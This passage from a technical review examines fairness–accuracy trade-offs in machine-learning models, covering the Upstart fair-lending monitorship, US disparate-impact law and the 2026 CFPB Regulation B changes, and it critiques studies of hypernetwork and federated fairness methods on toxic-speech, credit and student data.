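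Neither lender in the first case can easily close the pooled gap. If the first accepted every applicant from group B, that group's pooled rate would rise only to 36%. The second would have to accept half of its applicants from group B and only a fifth of those from group A, so its own acceptance rates would no longer be equal. It therefore seems reasonable to hold each lender responsible for its own decisions and for its influence on who applies. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), a law firm's final report on an online lending platform, recommends that lenders also check their marketing, because it can affect the pool of applicants.

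### Who may choose

An applicant just below the threshold would choose whichever setting led to a loan, and a loan officer who could change the setting for each case could favour anyone. It is better for the deployer to fix the setting as a policy for a defined set of decisions, and to record who chose it and why. The developer makes part of the choice earlier by deciding which preferences to train on, which limits how fair the fairest setting can be.

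Outsiders may have little power over this choice, as the Upstart case shows. In December 2020 the company agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced the difference. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but declined the one on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose, and the monitor could not impose it.

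### Less discriminatory alternatives

That dispute matters because US discrimination law can penalise a company for passing over a fairer option. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three-step test that courts generally apply to employment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act:

1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice has a disparate impact, meaning systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
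2. The employer can reply that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The plaintiff must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, one that serves the same goal with less disparate impact and that the employer could find without undue hardship.

A preference-conditioned model could make the third step much easier for a plaintiff, because the employer already has the alternatives and can find them by changing one number.

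Whether a fairer setting counts as an alternative depends on how much accuracy it may lose. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a strict definition that requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in one of these respects. The lender's middle rule is not a strict alternative to the unconstrained rule, because it increases the expected mistakes in group B. But many settings on a learned front may be dominated, and a deployer who uses one of them may well have a strict alternative inside the same model.

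Relman Colfax, the monitor, recommended a looser standard. It estimated the range in which the existing model's performance was likely to fall, and presumed that any fairer model within that range served the company's needs equally well. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. These approaches can give opposite answers on the same data. Suppose the existing model is right in 84.0% of 5,000 cases and a fairer setting in 83.4%. The margin of error on the existing model's accuracy is about one percentage point, so the fairer setting is within its range. But if the two give different answers in only 150 cases, and the existing model is right in 90 of them, the 0.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.5 points, so the fairer setting is measurably worse.

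Upstart argued that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy, and that the monitor's standard would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The monitor replied that a measurable difference can be too small to matter in practice. It added that if alternatives must match the existing model exactly, companies will rarely adopt any, because developers optimise the existing model for the measure used in the comparison. It conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but said a court might also require a larger loss of accuracy than the monitor had recommended. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that no purely numerical definition will work and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

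Companies may also have to look for alternatives they don't yet know about. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), legal scholars have established a duty to search in many contexts. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when to stop. As a developer repeatedly retrains a model, the paper's algorithm calculates a high-probability upper bound on how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. The developer could show this bound to a court as evidence of good faith. The bound covers only more retraining of the same kind, so a different method might still find a fairer model.

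In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the final rule took effect on July 21 and expressly eliminates the "effects test", the regulation's version of disparate impact. The CFPB says the amendments clarify what the Act already requires. Under its reading, a lender doesn't violate the Act merely by choosing a less fair setting for a neutral model, although intentional discrimination remains illegal.

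Opponents dispute that reading in court. The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations sued on October 29, 2026, which Law360 counts as the second challenge in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. They argue that the rule reverses a longstanding ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

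The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which can narrow the gap by letting lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one to reduce its own disparities. NCLC, a consumer law organisation that represents the plaintiffs in the October suit, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule practically ends such programs for profit-making lenders.

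A lender who plots the front and picks a less fair setting therefore faces little risk under the CFPB's current rule, but the plot could be used as evidence against the lender if the courts overturn that rule. An employer's plot could already be used this way, because the rule covers only credit and leaves Title VII unchanged. Either would be in a stronger position if it had recorded, when it chose the setting, how much accuracy the fairer settings would have lost and why that loss mattered to the business.

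## Does the approach work with text, many groups and scattered data?

Most of the experiments above use tables or photographs, two groups and one pool of data. The few tests outside this setting had mixed results. A hypernetwork gave orderly control over a text classifier, and hypernetworks partly worked with data spread across several organisations, but a similar design failed on student records. For groups defined by several attributes at once, the method covered below isn't preference-conditioned.

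### Toxic posts

The text classifiers that platforms use to flag toxic posts are often less accurate for some groups of authors than for others. In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) used a hypernetwork to trade overall accuracy against accuracy parity, which requires a classifier to be right equally often in each group. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' accuracies.

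Since accuracy has no useful gradient, they train on a surrogate called Group Accuracy Parity, or GAP:

GAP = (WCE_A − WCE_B)²

Here WCE is a group's weighted cross-entropy, which gives the rarer label more weight. Two groups can have the same WCE but different accuracies, so Gupta and colleagues go too far when they write that GAP corresponds one-to-one with the accuracy gap and so avoids the usual mismatch between a surrogate and the measure it replaces. Suppose toxic and safe posts are equally common, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 for every post in group A. It is right every time, with an average loss of 0.51. In group B it gives the correct label a probability of 0.94 for 80% of posts and 0.1 for the rest. The average loss is again 0.51, so GAP is practically zero, but the accuracy gap is 20 percentage points.

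The hypernetwork, SUHNPF, looks for models that meet the Fritz John conditions, a test for optimality. With two losses and no constraints, these conditions reduce to Pareto stationarity, which is necessary but not sufficient for optimality. *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes them as a guarantee of optimality even when the losses aren't convex. The hypernetwork's task was also fairly easy because the researchers froze the layers that turn text into features, leaving only the final classification layer to depend on the preference.

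The text experiments used two datasets. Davidson contains 24,783 tweets. Another program sorted them by whether the author seemed to write in African American or standard American English. Wilds contains about 90,000 comments directed at men or women. The table shows results for BERT, a pretrained language model. The weight on accuracy is α, and the weight on GAP is 1 − α. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate.

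| α | Davidson: accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | F1 | Wilds: accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 88.9% | 5.9 | 0.71 | 84.7% | 3.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 88.5% | 4.2 | 0.70 | 84.6% | 3.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 88.1% | 2.7 | 0.69 | 84.5% | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 87.7% | 1.2 | 0.67 | 84.5% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 87.3% | 0.1 | 0.66 | 84.4% | 0.3 | 0.58 |

Lowering α shrinks the gap every time, in fairly even steps. This is better control than most of the methods above achieved, including the text classifiers of Du and colleagues. The last row, for α = 0, is less certain. The loss there contains only GAP, and a classifier that gives every post a score of 0.5 would minimise it. The row's figures also match those of a separate experiment in which the researchers trained an ordinary model on cross-entropy plus a fairness penalty, so they may not come from the hypernetwork.

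Gupta and colleagues conclude that GAP gives better trade-offs than two other fairness losses because its gap is smaller at every α. But the same α can set different trade-offs for different losses. On Davidson, one of the other losses reached 87.9% accuracy with a gap of 2.4 points at α = 0.25, while GAP reached 88.1% with a gap of 2.7 points at α = 0.5, so neither result was better on both measures. GAP's clearer advantage is that its front extends to smaller gaps, which is unsurprising because the other two losses target error rates rather than accuracy.

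The Wilds front looks worse when compared with a trivial classifier. Only 14% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that labels every comment safe is right 85.7% of the time, with an accuracy gap of 1.3 points between the groups. If the test comments have the same mix, this classifier dominates every row of the table except the last. Its F1 for toxic comments would be zero, which is why accuracy and the accuracy gap are a poor pair of objectives when one label is rare. The models' F1 also fell from 0.65 to 0.58 as the gap closed, while accuracy hardly changed.

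On Davidson, accuracy parity may even push the model in the wrong direction. Earlier researchers worried that classifiers flag too many posts in African American English. But annotators had labelled about 97% of those posts toxic, compared with 75% of the others. The accuracy-only model was wrong on 15.5% of the posts in African American English. Only about 3% of these posts were labelled safe, so wrongly flagged posts can account for at most about 3 of those 15.5 points. The rest are posts labelled toxic that the model let through. The easiest way to raise accuracy on posts in African American English is therefore to flag more of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels limit their results, but they don't report false positive rates, so readers can't tell whether the fairer settings wrongly flagged these posts more or less often.

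The hypernetwork saved less time than in the earlier comparisons. Training one BERT model took about 100 minutes. The hypernetwork added 60 minutes to that, plus 20 for each setting the user wanted to extract, so five settings took 260 minutes instead of the 500 needed to train five separate models. With two settings, both approaches take about 200 minutes.

### Intersections of groups

Fairness for each attribute separately doesn't guarantee fairness for combinations of attributes. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and accepts 70 white women, 70 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. The acceptance rate is 50% for women, men, white applicants and Black applicants, so the parity gaps for gender and race are both zero. But the largest gap between the four intersectional groups is 0.40.

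The number of intersectional groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Three attributes with two values each give eight groups. A developer who treated error and each group's loss as separate objectives would have nine objectives, and a grid of preferences in steps of 0.1 would have 43,758 points. No user could sensibly choose among that many, and the network would have to learn a much larger front.

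The groups also get smaller, which makes their rates harder to measure. A test set of 150 people splits into eight groups of about 19. Even if a classifier accepts 70% of every group in the long run, the largest gap between the eight measured rates will average about 0.30 by chance. With two groups of 75, it would average 0.06.

*APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) combines all the groups into one fairness loss, the average absolute difference between the rates of every pair of groups. Having fewer objectives keeps the problem manageable, but the average can hide a disparity affecting a small group. If a lender accepts 50% of applicants from each of seven groups and 10% from the eighth, the average difference is only 0.10, although the largest is 0.40.

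APFEx stands for Adaptive Pareto Front Explorer. At each step, it chooses the direction of training in one of three ways:

- Multiple-gradient descent, as described above.
- Adaptive weighting, which gives more weight to the losses that have improved least.
- Random weighting, which draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution when training has stalled.

Despite its name, the algorithm returns a single set of weights. The model is not conditioned on preferences, so a user who wants another trade-off has to train again.

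Mondal and colleagues report that the intersectional versions eliminated the fairness gap on four of five datasets. The accuracies suggest a simpler explanation.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, parity loss | Accuracy, both fairness losses | Gaps in acceptance and true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3% | 76.0% | 76.1% | 0 |
| COMPAS | 65.1% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0 |
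| German Credit | 77.2% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 0 |
| Heart Disease | 82.2% | 42.4% | 57.6% | 0 |

On COMPAS and Heart Disease, the accuracies of the two fairness versions add up to exactly 100%, as would happen if one version predicted "yes" for everyone and the other "no". On Adult, 76% is the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. The fairness gaps were also exactly zero in all ten runs, which is almost impossible for a working classifier with small groups. These models almost certainly ignore their inputs, although Mondal and colleagues call the COMPAS result "a principled approach to eliminating discriminatory bias".

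This outcome is likely because the settings give the fairness loss ten times the weight of the prediction loss. The proof that APFEx converges to a Pareto stationary point doesn't rule it out. As shown above, a model that gives everyone the same score can be Pareto stationary simply because its gap is zero.

CelebA, by far the largest of the five datasets, is the exception. With groups defined by gender and hair colour, the version with both losses predicted smiling with 84.9% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for the ordinary model. Its parity gap was 0.025 and its gap in true positive rates was 0.006, while both gaps were about 0.20 for the ordinary model. The researchers appear to have measured the ordinary model's gaps for one attribute at a time, so its intersectional gaps may have been even wider. This is good evidence that training for intersectional fairness can work when every group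 is large, but it doesn't show that one model can cover the whole trade-off for many groups.

### Training without pooling data

Federated learning suits organisations such as hospitals or banks that can't share their records. In the standard version, a server sends the current model to these organisations, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own records, and the server averages the trained models and sends out the averaged model for the next round.

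A preference-conditioned model raises two further difficulties in this setting. The clients' data differ, so their Pareto fronts differ too, and the choice of a preference may itself be confidential. Ye and Tang (2024), in *PraFFL*, address both with the same divided classifier as in HetPFL, where the clients share the first part and each client's own hypernetwork generates the last. One round of training works as follows:

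1. The server sends the shared part to some of the clients.
2. Each client trains the shared part for accuracy alone, while its hypernetwork's preference stays fixed at (½, ½).
3. The client freezes the shared part and trains its hypernetwork on many random preferences, using Chebyshev scalarization.
4. The client returns only the shared part, and the server averages the versions it receives.

The hypernetwork and the client's preferences never leave the client. The formula divides each loss by its preference number, so a larger number for fairness allows a larger fairness gap.

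Ye and Tang compared 1,001 settings of PraFFL with five federated methods that each give one model. PraFFL had a larger hypervolume than any of them on all four datasets, by 1% to 14% by their count. But this compares a thousand points with one. On Adult, a method called AgnosticFair had an error rate of 15.0% and a parity gap of 0.103. Another, FedFB, had an error rate of 24.2% and no gap, which is about what one gets by predicting a low income for everyone. The reported figures imply a reference point of (1.1, 1.1), so the hypervolume of these two average results together is

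0.950 × 0.997 + 0.858 × 0.103 = 1.036,

compared with 1.010 for PraFFL. Pooling all five older methods in the same way gives 0.776 on COMPAS and 1.106 on Bank, while PraFFL reached 0.772 and 1.100. PraFFL's real advantage is that a client can move between settings without training again, not that the classifiers are better. At its fairest setting on Adult, the average error rate was 28.5%, worse than predicting a low income for everyone, and a gap of 0.013 remained.

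Ye and Tang acknowledge that many of PraFFL's settings give dominated models and that it did poorly on COMPAS and Bank. They attribute this to overfitting and surrogate losses, two of the five causes described above. The results also depend on how each client divides its 30 passes through its data per round between the shared part and the hypernetwork. More passes for the shared part made the models better overall, but the hypernetwork then learned some preferences badly. With an equal split on COMPAS, the front had a gap between error rates of 0.43 and 0.48.

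PraFFL was also slow. On COMPAS, three runs took 549 minutes in total, while four of the five older methods took between 105 and 117. This overhead is much larger than the 5% to 20% typical of the conditioned models above, probably in part because each hypernetwork step averages over 64 preferences.

### From local fronts to a global one

A client's own front doesn't describe the decisions of all clients together. As with the two lenders above, models that are fair within each client can be unfair on the combined data. Averaging the clients' hypernetworks doesn't solve this, because one may work well for accuracy and another for fairness.

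Ye and Tang's later system, HetPFL, therefore adds a fusion network on the server. This network takes a preference and returns a weight for each client, and the server uses these weights to combine the clients' hypernetworks. A client whose hypernetwork is good at the fair end of the front can then count for more when the user asks for fairness. HetPFL also draws preferences from the learned distribution described earlier, instead of uniformly as PraFFL does.

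The table shows how much each change contributes to the hypervolume on the combined data. The first column is essentially PraFFL.

| Global hypervolume | Neither change | Fusion only | Learned preferences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.719 | 0.793 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| COMPAS | 0.613 | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.626 |
| Bank | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.886 | 0.898 |
| Adult | 0.750 | 0.846 | 0.813 | 0.846 |

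Fusion accounts for the whole gain on Adult. On COMPAS, fusion works better alone than with learned preferences, probably because those preferences cover the middle of the Pareto front poorly. On Bank, nothing makes much difference.

HetPFL's advantage over PraFFL may be larger when there are many clients. With 10 clients, the two had almost the same global hypervolume, 0.808 for HetPFL and 0.807 for PraFFL. With 100 clients, HetPFL's was 0.814 and PraFFL's fell to 0.578.

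Fusion gives up some of the privacy PraFFL protects. After the last round, each client sends the server its hypernetwork and the features the shared part computes for every person in its data. The server also needs each person's outcome and group to calculate the losses. Ye and Tang note that sending features instead of raw records is common practice, but features can still reveal a lot about a person. A bank that joined because it could keep its records private might not accept this step.

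### Choosing student records

Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, tried to control fairness in a system that uses Open University data to predict which students will fail a course. Each student has up to 39 records, such as age, assessment results and clicks on course material. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) selects 20 of these records, and a classifier uses them to predict whether the student will pass. The agent makes no decisions about the students, so the study doesn't test fairness in a sequence of decisions that affect people.

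For fairness, another network tries to guess four protected features (gender, age, home area and previous education) from the classifier's last hidden layer. The less it can guess, the fairer the system counts as being. A hypernetwork takes a preference w, from 0 for accuracy to 1 for fairness, and generates weights θ₂. The agent runs with

θ = (1 − α) θ₁ + α θ₂,

where θ₁ are its ordinary weights. This resembles YODO's line between two sets of weights, but here the developer fixes α and the user changes only θ₂. A small α would therefore leave the preference with little influence. In one version the hypernetwork adjusts only the agent, and in another it adjusts the classifier too.

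Neither version worked. The table shows the equalized odds gap at both ends of the scale for four ways of pooling the selected records into one description of the student.

| Pooling | No hypernetwork | Agent only, w = 0 | Agent only, w = 1 | Agent and classifier, w = 0 | Agent and classifier, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.171 | 0.175 |
| Maximum | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.171 |
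| Mean | 0.106 | 0.132 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| Rep-the-Set | 0.143 | 0.160 | 0.172 | 0.179 | 0.166 |

In six of the eight comparisons, the setting for fairness had the larger gap, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The F1 score also barely changed. Hinkenhuis and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that the hypernetwork behaves almost the same for every preference. With maximum or mean pooling, the system without a hypernetwork was fairer than the system with one at any setting shown.

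The agent's selections did change, but in the wrong direction. With mean pooling and the hypernetwork adjusting only the agent, the agent selected the student's age in 63% of cases at w = 0 and 93% at w = 1, while the share for gender rose from 57% to 80%. Hinkenhuis and colleagues write that the protected features don't differ strongly between the two settings, but their table shows these increases. The predictions stayed much the same, perhaps because age and gender are weak predictors of who passes.

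They suggest several causes, none of which they tested. The prediction loss may have overwhelmed the fairness signal, or the gradients may have been too weak by the time they reached the hypernetwork. They also used one learning rate for every part, which they now think was very likely a mistake. Because all the parts trained at once, the hypernetwork had to adjust an agent whose classifier kept changing.

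The distribution of preferences is another possible cause. Hinkenhuis and colleagues drew w uniformly, and Celik and colleagues had found that the front on COMPAS almost vanished when extreme preferences were only slightly rarer than under uniform sampling. Drawing more values near 0 and 1 would be an easy way to test this. But even a responsive hypernetwork might not have narrowed the gap in the table, because the researchers measured equalized odds. Hiding a student's group from the classifier's last layer instead pushes the system towards demographic parity, which means equal rates of positive predictions across groups.
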